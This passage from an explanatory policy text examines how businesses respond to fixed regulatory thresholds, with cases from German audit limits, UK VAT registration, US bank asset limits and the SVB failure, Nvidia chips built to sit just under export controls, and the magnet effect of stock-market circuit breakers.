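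Germany and Spain have similar tax rates and fairly similar levels of trust in public institutions, so the design of the rules is a plausible explanation. But the two countries differ in other ways, and Klimsa and Ullmann say they cannot show directly that the design caused the difference. They point to a 2019 study of Jamaica by Tennant and Tracey, which also found no bunching at an enforcement line based on both revenue and taxes paid. DeBacker and colleagues suggest that the size of the jump in audit rates could explain why Jamaican and Spanish companies behaved differently, but the earlier studies had no audit data to test this.

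If the design matters, it lets a government concentrate its auditors on large firms without giving smaller ones much reason to shrink or cheat. But a rule that is hard to game may also be hard to follow, and part of the German result may come from firms not paying attention. That protection would weaken if advisers or software tracked the limits for them.

### British companies that register by choice

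In the UK, a business must register for value-added tax (VAT) when its taxable turnover over 12 months passes a threshold, which was £85,000 in 2019. It then has to charge VAT on its sales and file VAT returns, so its tax and paperwork both jump, but it can reclaim the VAT it pays on its purchases.

Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2019), in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, studied almost one million companies between 2004 and 2015. They found clear bunching below the threshold, but on average 43% of the companies below it had registered anyway. Some had shrunk from above the threshold the year before, but that cannot be the main reason they were registered. Almost half of the companies that were registered and below the threshold in 2004–05 were still registered three years later, and more than a third were after five years.

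A company below the VAT registration threshold can gain by registering if its customers are VAT-registered businesses. Suppose it sells £80,000 of goods a year and spends £30,000 on supplies, before VAT at 20%. If it does not register, it pays £6,000 of VAT on its supplies and cannot reclaim it. If it registers, it adds £16,000 of VAT to its bills, which its customers reclaim. The company also reclaims its own £6,000, so it is £6,000 better off before paperwork costs.

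By contrast, a company that sells to households and cannot raise its prices is worse off if it registers. Of the £80,000 its customers pay, £13,333 is now VAT. It still reclaims £6,000, so it loses £7,333 and has a good reason to keep its turnover just below the threshold.

The records fit this account. Companies were more likely to register by choice if they sold less to consumers, spent more on supplies relative to sales, or faced weaker competition, which makes it easier to pass the tax on. A one-standard-deviation change in any of these raised the probability of registering by choice by 4 to 5 percentage points. Among companies unlikely to do so, Liu and colleagues found more bunching where consumers bought a larger share of the output and supplies cost less. Some of the bunching seems to come from companies that under-report their sales.

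Paperwork probably matters less in Britain than in Finland, where some businesses stayed below the VAT threshold to avoid it. The British threshold is roughly ten times as high, so the same paperwork would cost a much smaller share of revenue, and Liu and colleagues describe the UK's VAT system as extremely simple. For a British company that sells to other businesses, the right to reclaim VAT can easily be worth more than the cost of filing.

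## Banks that stay under an asset limit or merge to jump over it

An American bank that outgrows an asset limit only takes on more duties, whereas a British company can gain from registering for VAT. Congress wrote several of these asset limits into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. It wanted the strictest rules to apply to banks whose failure could damage the whole economy, and it used total assets, mostly a bank's loans and securities, as a proxy for that danger.

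The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) explains why any single asset limit is debatable. Each bank is only slightly larger than the next one down, and banks vary in many other ways, so no amount of assets clearly marks where a bank becomes dangerous to others. But assets are easy to check, and the Service's *Over the Line* describes that simplicity as a strength.

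The strictest set of rules, which the law calls enhanced prudential standards, began at $50 billion in assets. It included stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession, and yearly plans for winding the bank up if it failed. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, describes how the rules tightened further at $250 billion. Congress relaxed the law in 2018, and a year later regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with several smaller steps.

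| Total assets | What began there under the 2010 act | What began there after 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Supervision by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a cap on debit-card fees, stress tests run by the bank | The first two only |
| $50 billion | Stress tests run by the Federal Reserve (the Fed), stricter capital and liquidity rules, wind-up plans | Nothing |
| $100 billion | Nothing | Fed stress tests every two years, some liquidity rules |
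| $250 billion | Still stricter capital and liquidity rules | Yearly Fed stress tests, tighter liquidity rules |
| $700 billion | Nothing | The strictest liquidity rules, and paper losses on some bonds reduce capital |

The cost of the debit-card cap is the easiest of these to estimate. When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the customer's bank. Under the Fed's 2011 rule, a bank with $10 billion or more in assets could charge at most 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, and one cent more if it met fraud-prevention standards. With the extra cent, the maximum fee on a $40 purchase is 24 cents, while the average fee before the cap was 44 cents. A bank whose customers make 50 million such payments a year therefore loses about $10 million a year by reaching $10 billion in assets.

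An owner can't escape the cap by running two banks with $6 billion each, because the rule adds the assets of affiliated companies together. But only assets on December 31 count, so a bank slightly over $10 billion can sell some securities before then and keep its higher fees.

### Slower growth below the line

*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the Dodd-Frank limits expanded their assets and lending more slowly and charged higher interest rates on loans. This makes sense for a bank with little room left, since it can turn away the least profitable borrowers first. Share prices in the study also suggest that investors expected the new rules to cost banks more if they were above the limits. Most of this looks like a real change in how banks operate, and borrowers bear part of the cost.

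The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) uses quarterly filings from 2016 to 2023 to compare banks' sizes before and after the $50 billion line was removed. While the line was in force, about 75% of filings showing assets of $40 billion to $60 billion were below $50 billion. After its removal, that share fell, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. A new cluster appeared below the $100 billion line, and a weaker one below $250 billion, where the rules tighten less.

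The banks clustered below $100 billion have around $90 billion in assets, probably to leave room for sudden deposits. A bank has less control over its size than a company deciding whether to send an invoice, because a few large customers can deposit billions of dollars in a week.

Few banks are large enough to appear in these data. Only four grew past $100 billion in the years before the change and five in the years after it. Each bank also counts once a quarter, so a single bank that stayed at $90 billion from 2020 to 2023 would add 16 observations to the cluster. Government payments to households and businesses also swelled deposits during the pandemic, making the cluster harder to interpret. The result at $50 billion is more convincing, because the old cluster faded once the limit there no longer applied, as the clusters at Pakistan's old tax notches did when those notches were removed.

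Researchers can also use the size of a cluster to estimate what the rules cost. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, built a model in which banks weigh the profit from growing against the cost of regulation, then looked for the cost that would produce the clustering in the data. Their estimates are substantial but well below the figures banks report. For a bank just above $50 billion, the Cleveland Fed puts the published estimate at about $4 million a year, of which only about $1 million comes from the rules that began at $50 billion.

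If such a bank earns 1% of its assets, or $500 million a year, the extra $1 million is 0.2% of its profit. Even a cost this small can keep a bank below the threshold, just as small costs kept American corporations below the $10 million audit line. Banks have an obvious reason to exaggerate when they tell regulators what a rule costs. Estimates from bunching can be too low, because banks that cannot easily control their growth will cross a threshold even when doing so is expensive.

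### Why banks cross by a wide margin

*Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* finds that banks that crossed $10 billion in assets grew more slowly as they approached the threshold, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks.

Suppose a bank has $9.9 billion in assets. Each extra $1 billion would add $10 million to its yearly profit, but crossing the asset limit would cost it $10 million a year in debit-card fees.

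| Assets after growing | Extra yearly profit before the cap | Cost of the cap | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.2 billion | $3 million | $10 million | –$7 million |
| $10.9 billion | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| $15 billion | $51 million | $10 million | +$41 million |

A bank that grows by 5% a year needs about two years to get from $9.9 billion to $10.9 billion, and for most of that time it would earn less than if it had stayed at $9.9 billion. A merger lets it skip this period. The AI developer in the earlier model could choose the size of its training run in a single decision, so it didn't face this problem.

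If the other bank in a merger was also below $10 billion, its customers' card payments come under the cap too. With 25 million payments a year, that would reduce the gain in the last row by another $5 million. A partner is therefore more attractive if it earns little from debit cards or is already above the line and has lost the fees.

The line therefore keeps some banks smaller than they would like to be and gives others a reason to become much larger.

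### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, kept growing instead of stopping below an asset limit. It had $51 billion in assets at the end of 2017, $71 billion at the end of 2019 and $211 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of securities. Depositors withdrew $40 billion the next day, and California closed the bank on March 10 with another $100 billion in withdrawals expected, according to a March 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website.

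The 2018 law raised the main asset threshold for enhanced standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. It also let the Fed apply enhanced standards to banks with more than $100 billion, and the Fed applied a lighter version to them. SVB passed $100 billion in late 2020, but the Fed uses a four-quarter average, so the lighter standards did not apply to it until 2021. Banks new to the standards then had a transition period before their first Fed stress test, and banks of this size took the test only in even years, so SVB, which failed in 2023, was not due to take its first until 2024.

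Under the old threshold, SVB would have been subject to the enhanced standards by about 2018 and would probably have faced its first Fed stress test around 2020. It would also have had to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In its April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) estimated that SVB would have fallen about 9% short of this requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

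*Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (regreport.info, 2023) quotes the review's cautious conclusion that tougher requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient. The figures support that caution. SVB could have closed a 9% gap by swapping some of its bonds for safer, shorter ones, and no liquidity rule requires a bank to be able to pay out $140 billion, about four-fifths of SVB's deposits, in two days. An earlier stress test might also have missed the problem, since the Fed's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed low interest rates.

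Many people put the main blame on supervision instead. Supervisors can order a bank of any size to fix a dangerous weakness, and SVB's had 31 open findings against it when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. In its review, the Federal Reserve accepted that supervisors underestimated the danger and did too little about the problems they found. Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB’s Interest Rate Risk* reports that the Fed's inspector general also concluded that examiners should have looked harder at the effect of rising interest rates on SVB's bonds. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes the review's criticism of the 2018 reform and points to inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises.

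Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, commissioned a new outside review in 2026. She said supervisors knew of the major weaknesses at least nine months before SVB failed, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). The review's preliminary findings reassess three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026), so they add limited new evidence. Bowman also favours raising the asset thresholds. Her critics reply, in another letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, that both official post-mortems faulted the 2019 rules as well as the supervisors.

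There is strong evidence that supervision failed, but this does not rule out faults in the rules. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review found that the 2019 changes had also encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. A fixed trigger is useful partly because it applies even when officials hesitate, but SVB's requirements took effect after such long delays that the bank could triple in size and fail before its first stress test. Any safeguard with a long phase-in has this weakness when what it covers grows quickly.

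### Lending that moves outside the banks

A bank that stops growing at $9.9 billion still has examiners and must follow capital rules. Lending can also move to firms that are not banks, such as mortgage companies and private credit funds, which is regulatory arbitrage across institutions. These firms raise money from investors and banks instead of taking deposits, so bank asset thresholds do not apply to them however large they grow. Aggregation rules don't help either, because the new lender usually has no common owner with the old one.

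Non-bank lenders nearly doubled their share of new US home loans between 2007 and 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018) that these lenders gained most where banks faced the heaviest regulatory pressure. Their model attributes about 60% of the growth to regulation and about 30% to better technology. The 60% figure covers much more than asset limits, including capital rules and lawsuits over old mortgages, and it depends on how well the model separates the effects of regulation and technology.

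The risk can also return to the banks. In 2013 US regulators warned banks about lending to companies already deep in debt. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, found that the largest banks cut this lending while non-banks expanded theirs, and that the non-banks also borrowed more from banks. Shifting the loans to non-banks may still have made the system somewhat safer, because investors in a private credit fund, unlike SVB's depositors, usually cannot demand their money back overnight, and the fund's owners take the first losses.

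### Raising the lines and tying them to growth

The 2019 thresholds are fixed in dollars, so inflation and economic growth make them stricter every year, as inflation has done with the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold. In January 2026 Bowman suggested adjusting them by nominal GDP, the total value of the economy's output at current prices. A J.P. Morgan analyst cited by Banking Dive calculated that nominal GDP had risen 49% since the end of 2018. Adjusting for that growth would raise the $100 billion threshold to about $140–150 billion, the $250 billion threshold to about $350–370 billion and the $700 billion threshold to about $1 trillion.

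The same analyst believed that US Bancorp had been selling assets and packaging loans for sale to investors in order to delay reaching $700 billion. If so, the bank's reported size shrank while many of the loans remained outstanding under other owners.

Banks argue that a fixed asset threshold gradually covers more firms whose risk has not changed. Trade groups asked the Fed to raise the thresholds and then adjust them automatically, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in June. They also expect higher thresholds to let banks judge mergers on their merits. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks in the past decade, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 in *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026). Asset thresholds are only one possible reason for the low number, since mergers can also fail over price or official approval.

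The banks hope for more consolidation, but critics fear that fewer and larger banks could mean less competition, worse service and more damage when one fails. The choice of index also matters. Consumer prices rose only about 29% over the analyst's period, so tying the $100 billion line to inflation would have moved it to roughly $129 billion. An inflation index keeps the line at the same real size, which is better if the harm from a failure depends on how much depositors and borrowers could lose in real terms. If the harm depends on how large the bank is relative to the economy, a GDP index is better because it keeps the line at the same share of the economy.

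Indexing also leaves the notch in place. The Fed is considering updating the threshold every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), which would give banks a date to wait for. Suppose the economy and a $90 billion bank both grow by 5% a year. The bank passes $100 billion in the third year. In the fifth year it has $115 billion, the threshold rises to about $128 billion, and the bank drops out of the stricter rules without shrinking. A bank that foresees this may hold back its growth for two or three years. Yearly updates would remove most of that incentive.

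A $150 billion threshold would not have exempted SVB, which had $211 billion in assets and had passed $150 billion about six months after passing $100 billion. Petrou (2025), in *Why Scoring is Better Than Tailoring*, argues that the current categories ignore much of what makes a bank risky and proposes replacing them with a score. Regulators already score the largest global banks on 12 indicators, including complexity and links to other firms, but the Congressional Research Service found no obvious cutoff in those scores either.

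The Fed can change only some of the thresholds itself. Congress set the $10 billion thresholds for debit-card fees and consumer supervision, the requirement to stress-test banks above $100 billion, and the $250 billion threshold for enhanced standards. In January 2026, House Republicans proposed indexing such thresholds to nominal GDP, and Senator Katie Britt planned a Senate bill in September, according to *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026). In early December, the Fed was still working on its own proposal.

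## AI chips designed to fall just under export limits

A chip maker can make a weaker chip for the country that an export limit covers and keep selling its best chips everywhere else, whereas a bank that stays under an asset limit has to turn business away. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, has made weaker chips for China several times since 2022.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, set the limits to try to stop China from using advanced AI for weapons and surveillance. BIS argued in 2022 that China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes it hard to tell what a buyer will do with a product. A chip's speed is easier to check, so BIS uses it as a proxy.

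### Two limits in October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip reached both of two limits, and the bureau planned to refuse most applications. One limit was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832.

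The other limit, 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s), was on how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, not counting transfers to and from its memory. This matters for training a large model because the work is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the links are slow, the chips spend part of their time waiting.

A chip could be exported if it fell below just one of the two limits, so Nvidia only had to reduce one specification. It modified its A100 to make the A800, and the newer H100 to make the H800.

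| Chip | Processing performance (limit 4,800) | Link to other Nvidia chips | All links (limit 600 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 664 GB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 464 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 1,028 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 528 GB/s |

The last column adds the chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server, which also counted towards the data-rate limit. To get under the processing limit, Nvidia would have had to cut the H100's processing speed by 70%. It halved the chip's data rate instead and kept the same speed for the arithmetic used in AI training.

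### Either limit instead of both

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips its rule didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it restricted. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-rate test that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around. The processing limit of 4,800 now applied on its own, and both the A800 and the H800 exceeded it.

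With only that limit, Nvidia could have split the H100 design into four equal chips, each scoring 3,958, and a buyer could have wired four of them together to match the H100's processing power. BIS therefore added a limit on performance density, which is the processing score (now called total processing performance, or TPP) divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of silicon and a density of about 19.4. Splitting it into quarters reduces the score and the area equally, so each quarter would have the same density, far above the new limit of 5.92.

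BIS also created an intermediate tier. For chips in this tier, an exporter had to notify BIS before the first shipment and wait 25 days while officials decided whether to object. These were the rules for data-centre chips going to China:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification |
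| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification |

The rule covered gaming chips and other chips not sold for data centres only if their total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more, and even then exporting them required only a notification.

A seller now had to stay under every limit at once, as did the German firms that did not bunch just below their audit limits. But Nvidia had far more at stake than those firms and had complete control over its chips' specifications.

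### The H20 and three other chips

Nvidia soon had new chips for China, and each sat just below a different limit.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Limit it stays under | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | 4,708 | Does not count | TPP of 4,800 | 1.9% |

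Nvidia designed four chips to fall just below export limits. Each is within 4% of a different limit, which is too consistent to be chance, although a single trader with revenue just below a tax threshold may be there by chance. Three of the chips also avoid the intermediate tier, where a sale required only a notification. Nvidia apparently preferred to sell a weaker chip than to face a 25-day wait that might end in a refusal.

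The H20 does only 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but it keeps the H100's full 900 GB/s link because BIS no longer measured data rates between chips. It also reads its own memory faster, at 4,000 GB/s compared with the H100's 3,350 GB/s, because BIS had never limited memory bandwidth.

Memory speed matters most when a finished model is answering users. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read more or less the whole model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read that much and about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so its weak arithmetic hardly slows it down. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read the same model, so it is slower for a single user.

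The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip reads the model from memory once for all of them but must do more arithmetic for each additional user. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 300 on the H100. Training also requires a lot of arithmetic per memory read, so the H20 is much worse at it than the H100.

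### A licence for the H20, then a deal on the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its links to other chips, so officials were now restricting the features Nvidia had preserved under the earlier limits. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders, because a chip built to fit the limits on sales to one country is hard to sell elsewhere when those limits change. In July the administration told Nvidia it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

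In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 in return for a 25% fee to the government, JD Supra reports. The offer also covered AMD's MI325X. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory. Its TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times the H20's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. Officials now review export license applications case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the TPP of AMD's MI325X at 20,800, about 1% under the limit. AMD did not design the chip to fit the limit, because it was already on sale when BIS set the limit above it.

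Several conditions in the 2026 rule make it hard to design a chip to the new numbers:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter must explain any change to its specifications since launch.
- Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero.
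- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. In 2022, BIS had relied on the highest figures in the maker's own manuals and brochures.

Case-by-case review also gives officials more discretion to loosen a control as well as tighten it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up approvals.

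The same official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. China was also limiting purchases. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes the first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

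Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. In early December 2026 the rule still let exporters apply for H200 licences.

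### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Selling an H20 to China before April 2025 was lawful because the chip was below the export limits. Smugglers instead send restricted chips through other countries or lie about the buyer, which stricter performance limits don't prevent. American lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled one such case, an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

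Chinese companies could also rent time on restricted chips in data centres abroad, without importing them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and banned from China. An export lawyer it cites thinks the training may have taken place in foreign data centres.

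BIS restricted this in November 2026 with a new threshold. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for exports to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers.

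Twelve million TPP is equivalent to 757 H200s. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the same speed per chip, 757 H200s would take about five months. A Chinese company could therefore train a model of that size within the threshold, though leading models now need far more computing power.

The rule adds together the chips in data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't put 700 chips in each of two linked buildings and count them separately. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to check whether their sites count as linked and to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The law firm also calls BIS's claims about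 the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

### What the limits achieved

Under the 2022 limits, Chinese buyers lost some efficiency but little raw speed. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15%, to handle communication. Some of that work would have been necessary on H100s too, so the loss from the slower links was probably smaller.

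The 2023 limits reduced capability much more. A developer needs nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. Each H20 uses a piece of silicon as large as the H100's, and the extra chips need space, cabling and electricity. If Chinese developers did train on banned Blackwell chips abroad, that also suggests the lawful chips were a poor substitute.

Critics of the limits can cite the same chips. BIS published exact limits, and Nvidia designed a chip to meet them, reducing only what BIS measured. The chip was bad for training models but very good for running them, which also matters if the concern is military or surveillance use.

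Both arguments about the H20 are right. When a government publishes a limit, sellers will offer chips that fall just under it. The limit's effect depends on how closely the measured quantities reflect a chip's usefulness for the purposes that worry the government. Processing performance is a fairly good indicator of usefulness for training, which is also why some laws on AI developers count the arithmetic operations in a training run.

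It is much harder to say how far the limits held back Chinese AI as a whole, because developers could also rent chips, smuggle them or use ones they had stockpiled. The limits also gave China a reason to develop its own chips. A member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning about this in comments on the 2022 rule. By late 2026 China was refusing most H200 deliveries. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cited by Technopolis News, says China would rather build demand for its own chip industry.

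### Why Nvidia moved faster than BIS

Nvidia confirmed the A800 in November 2022, a month after the October 2022 rule. It had some warning, because in August the government had ordered it to seek licences for the A100, the H100 and future chips that matched the A100 on both measures. BIS did not revise the rule to cover the A800 until October 2023. News of the H20 came out in November 2023, and the government did not restrict that chip until April 2025.

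Much of this difference comes from the work each side has to do. Nvidia's engineers switch off parts of a finished chip, which is far quicker than designing a new one. They know exactly which limits to stay under, and sales worth billions of dollars easily cover the cost. BIS has to discover that a new chip is a problem, agree on a response with other departments, and write limits that suit every maker's products, including gaming chips it doesn't want to restrict. Before the 2023 revision, it worked through 43 public comments on 78 topics.

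BIS can't make up for this by announcing limits long in advance. It explained in 2023 that a six-month delay before the first rule took effect would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. It can act faster by writing to a single company, as the government did over the H20, but only after it has seen the product.

The longest regulatory delay involved rented access to chips. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres abroad, and asked cloud providers for advice on further rules. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced limits on the practice three years later.

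## Trading halts that switch on at a fixed price fall

Nvidia kept its chips below the export limits to avoid losing sales, but in a stock market a fixed trigger can draw prices towards it. If traders expect trading to stop once the market has fallen by a set amount, some may sell early, which pushes the market closer to the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when an index falls a set percentage below its previous close. The American rule uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges prepared with advisers from trading and investment firms, sets out the percentage falls that trigger a halt.

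| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

American exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. Subrahmanyam gives the main reasons for them in *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the British government. A pause lets traders calm down and orders build up, so the exchange can match many orders at once. It also gives investors who bought shares with borrowed money time to find cash when their brokers ask for it. Otherwise, the brokers may sell the shares and push prices down further.

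The first triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were 12% and 19% of the index in 1988. As share prices rose, these became smaller percentage falls, just as inflation reduced the real value of the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold. The exchanges had raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points by October 27, 1997, but that day the Dow reached the first at 2:36 p.m. after falling only 4.5%. Trading resumed at 3:06, and at 3:30 the index reached the second trigger, which closed the market for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, the consensus afterwards was that both triggers were too low. The small gap between them and the prospect of an early close may also have added to the selling after the first halt.

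### Selling before the halt

Subrahmanyam (1994) set out the argument for a magnet effect in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. His model has two trading periods and some traders who need to trade for reasons unrelated to the shares' value, such as a fund that has to pay departing clients. Without a circuit breaker, these traders split their sales between the periods, because selling everything at once lowers the price they get. If the market is close to a trigger, a halt may prevent them from selling in the second period, so they sell more in the first.

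Suppose the index is down 6.2% from its previous close and ten funds must each sell $200 million of shares today. Every $1 billion of sales pushes the index down by half a percentage point, and buyers reverse that fall within an hour. If each fund sells half now and half in an hour, the index falls to 6.7% below the close and recovers, then does the same after the second round of sales. If each fund sells everything now, the index falls to 7.2% below the close and trading stops. One fund could not prevent the halt by delaying half its sales, because that $100 million would change the index by only 0.05 percentage points.

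The argument assumes that traders cannot easily put off their sales until the next day and that the market cannot absorb all the sales at once. Subrahmanyam also describes an opposing theory, in which well-informed traders withdraw from a chaotic market because they can't tell what price they will get, and a halt brings them back. If so, the prospect of a halt might reassure some buyers. Laboratory evidence favours the magnet effect. In a 2001 experiment by Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, participants traded faster as the price approached a trigger.

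### Investors who buy with borrowed money

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive a magnet effect without assuming that anyone has to sell. In their model, optimists and pessimists disagree about how fast the value of shares will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. Whenever prices fall while the market is open, the optimists can sell some shares to repay part of the debt.

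A halt that lasts for the rest of the day removes this option. In the model, shares can lose almost any amount of value while the market is closed, and investors will not accept any risk of losing everything. The optimists must therefore repay all their loans by the time trading stops, and the pessimists have to buy the shares that the optimists sell.

If optimists own a share w of all wealth and would value the market at A, and pessimists would value it at B, the price without a circuit breaker is

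1 / (w/A + (1 − w)/B).

With A = 100, B = 98.5 and w = 0.9, this gives 99.85. When trading halts, the price must be 98.5, because the pessimists have to be willing to keep all their money in shares. They therefore set the price, although they own only a tenth of the wealth.

Traders foresee this drop, so the price becomes more sensitive to bad news as it nears the trigger. In the paper's main example, a quarter of the way through the day, daily volatility (the typical size of price swings) reaches 6% at the trigger, compared with at most about 3.2% without a circuit breaker. Three-quarters of the way through the day, the peak is 4.5%, because a halt would stop investors from trading for less time. Larger swings also make the price more likely to reach the trigger in the next 10 or 30 minutes.

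The result depends on borrowing. If the optimists are rich enough to own the whole market without loans, a circuit breaker can raise the price and reduce volatility. The rule also partly achieves its purpose in the model, making daily price ranges above 6% rarer but ranges of 4.5 to 6% more common.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) added a test on real prices to the published version of their paper. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used trades from 2013 to 2020 in futures contracts that track the S&P 500, and measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As the distance shrank, volatility rose faster and faster, trading increased and downward moves became more likely. This fits the model, but prices also swing more when the news is bad, whether or not a halt is near. Comparing a market with and without the rule is a better test,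 and China unintentionally provided that comparison.

### Four trading days in China

China's CSI 300, an index of 300 major shares, fell 45% between June and August 2015. Regulators responded with a circuit breaker that took effect on January 1, 2016. A 5% move in the index, up or down, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

According to *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. on January 4, the first trading day under the rule. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, but by 1:33 the index was down 7% and the market closed. On January 7 the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and down 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The market was open for less than 15 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the rule starting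 the next day.

A trader who still wanted to sell after the first halt knew that a further fall of two percentage points would end trading until the next morning. A magnet effect should be strongest under these conditions.

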